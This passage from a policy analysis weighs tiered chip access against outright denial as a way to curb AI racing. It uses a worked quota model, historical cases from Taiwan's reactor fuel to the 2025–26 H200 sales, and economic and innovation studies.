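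| Case and recipient | What the supplier limited | Condition | How easily it could withdraw access | Response | Evidence about racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel for Taiwan's reactors, 1970s | Enriched uranium | No nuclear weapons | At the next refueling | Gave up its weapons program | Good for one case, but Taiwan also relied on American defense |
| Computer tiers, 1996–2001, Tier 2 | Speed of each computer | License above the limit | New sales only | Bought few very fast machines | Weak, since the limit rarely mattered |
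| Diffusion Rule, 2025, middle tier | Number of chips | Security duties for large orders | New chips only | Protested and lobbied | Very weak, since BIS never enforced it |
| Gulf deals, 2025–26, UAE | Number of chips, later the list of buyers | Investment and security terms | New chips only | Bargained for more | Weak, since few countries have as much to offer |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026, foreign users | Use of the models | License | Within a day | European calls for independence | Weak, mostly statements |
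| Computer tiers, 1996–2002, India and China | Speed of each computer | Civilian use | New sales only | Imported computers and built their own | Moderate, but both had other motives |
| China Rule, 2007, Chinese companies | 59 types of product | No military use | New sales only | Imported less, did more research | Good on companies' research, indirect on AI |
| H20 and H200, 2025–26, China | Speed and, for the H200, number of chips | Approved buyers, no military use | New chips only | Beijing rationed imports | Direct but brief |
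| Rental rule, November 2026, Chinese companies | Rented compute | License above 12 million TPP | At once | Plans to use more domestic chips | Too recent to judge |

Only Taiwan gave up the program that worried its supplier. Taiwan needed new fuel every year or two and had no other protector. No rival in the table received a large and lasting offer, so nobody has observed how a rival would respond to one.

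### When a quota changes the decision

Suppose a state needs 100 units of compute and values each unit up to 100 at 1. It can start a domestic chip program that would add up to 50 units at a total cost of 30. If limited access already gives the state more than 70 units, the program would add less than 30 in value and wouldn't be worth starting. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning holds for others.

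gain from the program = useful units it adds − 30

With no imports, the program adds 50 units and the state gains 20. A secure quota of 50 leaves a gap of 50 for the program to fill, so the state still gains 20. A secure quota of 80 leaves a gap of only 20, so the state loses 10 by running the program.

The state also has to consider whether the supplier will keep selling. Chip factories take years to build, so the state must decide before it knows. Call the chance of a complete cutoff p. With a quota of 80, the program adds 50 useful units if the cutoff comes and 20 if it doesn't:

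expected gain = 50p + 20(1 − p) − 30 = 30p − 10.

This is positive once p is more than one third. The same sum for other quotas gives:

| Quota | Gain from the program if the quota is secure | Chance of a cutoff above which the program pays |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20 | It always pays |
| 50 | 20 | It always pays |
| 70 | 0 | Any chance at all |
| 80 | −10 | 33% |
| 90 | −20 | 50% |
| 100 | −30 | 60% |

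A quota weakens the buyer's incentive to build its own chips only if it nearly meets the buyer's need and the buyer trusts it to last. Even unlimited supply is not enough if the buyer thinks a cutoff is likely. A planner in Beijing who saw Washington reverse itself on the H20 within months could reasonably put the chance of a cutoff above one third.

The form of access matters too. The calculation assumes that the state loses all 80 units in a cutoff, as it would with rented compute. Chips that it owns would keep running. If it kept 60 of the 80 units, the program would fill a gap of 40, and the expected gain would be

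40p + 20(1 − p) − 30 = 20p − 10,

which is positive only when p is above one half. So owned chips do more to discourage a home program than the same amount of rented compute, which is awkward for the supplier, who prefers renting because it can close the account. Off-switches built into chips would have the same drawback. Ansari describes a proposal for chips that drop to 1 percent of their performance when a license expires, and he expects many states to reject any system that lets one government disable their hardware.

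The example treats the home program as all or nothing. If the state could build a program of any size at 0.6 per unit, a secure quota of 80 would shrink the program from 50 units to 20 without ending it. Chip factories are expensive even at low output, so all or nothing is the more realistic assumption for manufacturing. Software for domestic chips is easier to develop in small amounts.

### What the quota gives the buyer

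A supplier also has to count the compute it provides. In the example, a state with no imports builds its program and ends up with 50 units. With a secure quota of 50, it still builds the program and has 100, so the quota doubles the state's compute without slowing its chip industry. A secure quota of 80 stops the program but leaves the state with 80 units, 60 percent more than under denial.

The comparison changes if the home program could add 90 units for the same cost of 30. Under denial, the state would have 90 units. A secure quota of 75 would leave a gap of 25, too small to justify the program, so the state would have only 75. Selling chips would then slow both the state's chip industry and its AI.

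Much of the argument about selling chips to China is about how much compute China could make for itself. SemiAnalysis projected that, at the end of 2025, China's output of Ascend chips would be about an eighth of the number of chips American laboratories and cloud companies would have, and the American chips were faster. That is much closer to a weak domestic chip program than a strong one. This could change over a decade, especially if China learns to make its own advanced chipmaking equipment.

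Supplied chips have already strengthened a rival in one clear case. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained V3 and R1 on H800s that complied with the American limits of the time. It used these permitted chips to build a model that competed with American ones.

A stronger rival can also make the supplier's own developers hurry. An American company with a six-month lead over its Chinese rivals has less time to test its next model than one with a two-year lead. If safety work matters more than who makes the chips, a sale that reduces the buyer's incentive to race but shortens the American lead could do more harm than good.

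### Middle-tier countries

Few middle-tier countries could build an advanced chip industry at any price. Instead of a domestic chip program, they would turn to a national AI company with its own data centers, a contract with Huawei, or both. The example still applies, because these alternatives are worthwhile only if American supply falls far short of demand or looks unreliable.

Because the Diffusion Rule gave every middle-tier country the same allocation, the gap between allocation and demand would have varied widely. Iceland would probably never have used up its share, while India's was under 2 percent of what the planned Jamnagar campus alone could power. For a country with plans like that, a quota would have worked much like denial. The cap would have affected mainly the most ambitious countries and done little to reduce their ambition.

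Supply remains in doubt even though the government removed the caps. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the rescission left the underlying legal powers intact, including the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Malaysia and Singapore, which lost their free access in November 2026, now have a reason to keep a second supplier, even if BIS approves every application.

Controls on third countries have strained alliances before. CoCom's members distrusted one another and broke the rules even though, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), conditions for cooperation were unusually favorable. Washington grew frustrated with its allies' enforcement and extended its own controls to them, which set off political crises in the alliances.

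Middle-tier countries may show more restraint than their protests suggest. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that states would join a system of chip controls, whatever they thought of it at first, to keep their access to advanced chips, which are hard to stockpile. He acknowledges that such a system would also encourage evasion. A country that can't realistically build its own chips will probably comply. The UAE went further, investing in American data centers and discussing a new owner for G42. But it was bargaining for more access and had never been a rival, so its behavior shows that access can win concessions, not that access calms a race.

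### Rivals

How much compute a rival needs depends on how much the leader has. If China wants to match the United States, its need grows each time American companies build another data center, so a fixed quota covers a smaller share of that need every year.

The H200 offer was tiny by that standard. Washington reportedly cleared 750,000 chips, about 5 percent of the 14.3 million that SemiAnalysis projected for American laboratories and cloud companies. In the example, a quota of 5 leaves the program's gain at 20. BIS also designed the offer to keep China behind, so the offer could not satisfy a government that aims to catch up.

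Chinese companies have more modest needs than their government. Tencent, for example, may want only enough chips to serve its customers this year. But because Beijing rationed the imports, the supplier has to change the government's incentives as well as the companies'.

Simulations suggest something similar, but they are weak evidence, because AI agents trained on years of commentary about the chip war may only repeat what commentators expect. In *GPS-Bench* (2026), AI agents played 13 governments, companies and laboratories around the 2022 chip controls. When the agents chose their own partners, they formed 77 coalitions, none of which included members of both the American and Chinese sides. They accepted limited access only when the researchers required each agent to include a rival. Under that rule, 37 of 72 coalitions included both sides, and their terms allowed a tier of less powerful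 chips that both sides could verify but excluded the most advanced chips.

### What the formal models add

The economic work on dependence explains why trust matters so much. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model a dominant country that supplies a service other countries want. Their example is American financial services, and the model runs in three stages:

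1. Each government taxes or subsidizes its companies' use of the foreign service and of a home alternative.
2. The dominant country tells foreign companies to pay, or do as it asks, or lose the service.
3. Companies produce, with or without it.

In the basic version, the dominant country's threat is so strong that it takes the whole gain companies get from its service. Each government foresees this at the start, so its best policy is to block the foreign service completely and subsidize the home alternative, although every country would be better off if nobody made threats.

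The result changes if the dominant country can commit in advance to taking only a small, fixed share of the companies' profits. Other countries then use its service as much as they would if there were no threats, and both sides gain. In this model, a limit on the supplier reassures buyers, whereas a chip quota limits the buyers themselves.

Several of the model's assumptions fit chips badly. It assumes that foreign countries are identical, that the home alternative already exists, and, in the basic version, that the dominant country only wants money. A supplier that wants its rival to stay behind can hardly promise to let the rival keep the benefits of trade. Clayton and colleagues also say that complete separation is an extreme result of the basic version, and that their general model predicts only a tendency toward it. The model is therefore a better guide to US relations with India or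 Malaysia than with China.

It also suggests that a small home industry is worth a lot. With the kind of production function that Clayton and colleagues use, losing the foreign supplier multiplies the cost of the combined input by

(1 − s)^(−1/(e − 1)),

where s is the foreign supplier's share of spending and e measures how easily buyers can substitute one input for another. If e is 3, a buyer that spends 95 percent on the foreign supplier faces a cost 4.5 times as high after a cutoff. At 85 percent, the cost is 2.6 times as high. Moving a tenth of its spending to a home supplier removes much of the danger, so a careful government would keep a modest chip industry even under a generous quota. That would also make the supplier's threats weaker.

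Most models of AI races have no chip supplier, so they can't be used to compare a quota with outright denial. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) comes close, with a model in which competing developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Whether cheaper compute improves safety in this model depends on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more. Subsidizing a developer who cares much more about safety than its competitors often helps, but subsidizing one who cares only slightly more can do harm.

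Granting access to chips is like lowering their price for the recipient, so the result is a reason not to assume that supplying chips makes a rival more careful. That would depend on how the rival's laboratories used the extra compute. The model covers a single round of competition and leaves out the threat of a cutoff and the option of making chips at home.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two companies choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The companies find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. This may slightly favor renting compute to a rival, because a data center operator can see at least how much its tenants use, while outsiders can't see what a company does with chips it built itself.

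### Export restrictions short of a ban

The study by Liu and colleagues had a better comparison group than most studies of export controls. In a 2006 draft of the China Rule, BIS proposed to control 77 types of product, but it dropped 18 of them after public comments and a review. The researchers compared Chinese companies that had imported the 59 controlled products with companies that had imported only the 18 that BIS dropped.

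After 2007 the value of controlled goods that affected companies imported from the United States fell by 89.5 percent relative to the comparison group. Their imports from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers had evidently not filled the gap. The same companies raised research spending by 49.1 percent and patent applications by 41.3 percent. Their patents grew in fields both related and unrelated to the controlled products.

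Domestic suppliers of the controlled products raised their related patent applications by 361 percent, but from a very low baseline of about 0.02 applications per company per year, or one for every 50 companies. The increase was 0.07 applications per company per year.

The China Rule is relevant to tiered access because it was a partial control. Companies could still buy for civilian use, and BIS created a program for validated end users, the predecessor of the data center status in the Diffusion Rule. But most Chinese companies could not meet its requirements, and many American sellers avoided any deal that might get them into trouble. The rule therefore allowed little access in practice, and the response resembled the one critics expect from denial.

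Under a stricter method that needed complete records for every company, most of the estimates stayed positive, but several were no longer statistically significant. Affected companies' sales fell by 3.4 percent, so they were not better off. The supplier results rely on tax records from 2014 to identify who had supplied whom before 2007. A company that learned to make a controlled product after 2007 and then began selling it would count as an old supplier, which could exaggerate the effect.

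Patents are also weak evidence of whether a company can make a competitive product. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* studied Chinese companies affected by the Entity List, which restricts sales by company instead of by product. Their research spending relative to size rose by 16.58 percent in the following year, helped by government subsidies, but their innovation output rose little or fell. Denial may therefore make companies try harder for some years before they get results.

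Quotas can have the same effect as bans when the supplier tightens them. In 2010, China cut its export quotas for rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) found that the industries most exposed to the cuts increased both their rare-earth innovation and their exports relative to less exposed ones. Foreign buyers could still get rare earths from China, but they had learned that China would use its position as a supplier. In the worked example, this is equivalent to a higher chance of a cutoff.

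### Compute caps and new ideas

Models of AI races usually assume that compute decides who is ahead, but better algorithms matter too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied how much compute researchers need to invent them. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the main stage of training a language model, that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used. For each innovation, he used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total operations in the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

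Many of the experiments were small. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations. One H100 at its published speed could do that in

4 × 10^19 ÷ (989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 40,000 seconds,

or 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these needed many chips for testing.

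Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under different caps. About half could have been made with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, and about half could have been made on eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls were unlikely to slow it in rival states, which probably already had enough hardware.

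By that measure, even the strict rental rule of November 2026 is generous, since its limit of 758 H100s is about 95 times the eight-chip cap. But the hardware used to develop new innovations has been growing by a factor of 2.14 a year, and the number of operations by a factor of 2.53. Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s, which is above the limit.

He gives several reasons for caution. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the large tests that show whether an idea still works at full scale. The study covers only the pretraining of open models. It also counts every innovation equally, so it doesn't show whether the half that would still have happened under a cap contributed half of the progress. Researchers short of chips would also work differently, probably stopping experiments earlier and looking for ideas that save compute.

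The study suggests that the choice between a quota and denial affects a rival's scale more than its algorithms. A laboratory with a few hundred chips can invent many of the same methods as one with a hundred thousand, but the one with more chips can use those methods to train a larger model, run more copies of it and serve more customers. Denying chips to a rival would therefore hinder its companies from using new methods more than its researchers from inventing them.

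### Why the record cannot settle it

China and India both sought self-reliance before the denials often said to have caused it, yet China's chip fund grew faster after 2022. *High Technology Competition* describes a self-reliance campaign that began within weeks of the controls and repeated the language of earlier embargoes, but had far more money behind it. The record is consistent with a program that would have grown anyway and grew somewhat faster because of the controls.

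The two offers of limited access, the Diffusion Rule and the H200 shipments, also lasted only a few months each. Even if one of them had persuaded China to build fewer chip factories, the effect would not yet show in its chip output.

It is also hard to tell how access affects racing, because Washington denies chips to the countries it expects to race and sells them to the ones it trusts. If barred countries turn out to race harder, that may be why Washington barred them rather than a result of the denial.

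Liu and colleagues partly avoid this by comparing companies inside China. But their method measures the difference between two groups of companies, so it can't show how much China's total research effort increased. If the Chinese government moved engineers and subsidies from other industries toward the controlled products, the difference would grow even if China as a whole did no more research.

A direct test would compare two similar rivals, one with a secure quota and one without, but no other rival is similar enough to China. The closest available comparison is in Southeast Asia, where AI chip exports to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have required licenses since November 2026 and exports to some of their neighbors have not. If buyers in those four countries order many more Huawei chips over the next few years than similar buyers in neighbors without the requirement, that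 would be evidence that restrictions push middle-tier countries toward China. Researchers would have to account for the four countries' closer existing business ties with Chinese companies, since BIS chose them for their risk of diversion.

### The case for limited access and the case for denial

The case for limited access rests on Huang's argument that a ban gives domestic chipmakers a protected market. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls, together with public money and purchasing mandates, have made China's effort "more unified, urgent, and technologically ambitious". Supporters of limited access most often cite Huawei, which lost access to advanced chips and by August 2023 was selling a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made in China.

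On this view, denial delays China only temporarily but creates a permanent Chinese chip industry. Selling older chips would shorten the delay slightly, but it would keep Chinese developers on American software and leave Washington with something to withhold in a crisis. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* describes the Trump administration's conditional sales as a bet that controlled access will preserve some leverage. It also gives the critics' reply that American companies might be financing the AI that will replace them.

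Each chip withheld is compute the rival doesn't have, so the case for denial doesn't depend on predicting how the rival will react. In the short run, China's chip output probably depended more on equipment and yield than on motivation, so extra motivation would have produced few extra chips. The sales Washington was willing to allow were also far too small to change Beijing's plans. To persuade China to stop developing its own chips, the United States would have to sell it most of what it wanted and convince it that no later president would end the sales. Neither is likely, and anything less adds to China's compute while its chip program continues.

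For the next few years, the case for denial is stronger than the case for tiered access, because chips are scarce in China. It is weaker in the long run, because it depends on the gap still mattering once Chinese factories have caught up. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* traces much of the disagreement to forecasts about AI. Amodei, who expected extremely powerful AI by 2026 or 2027, favored strict controls to protect the American lead. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubted that the controls would work if progress took a decade or longer, since China could use the time to build its own factories.
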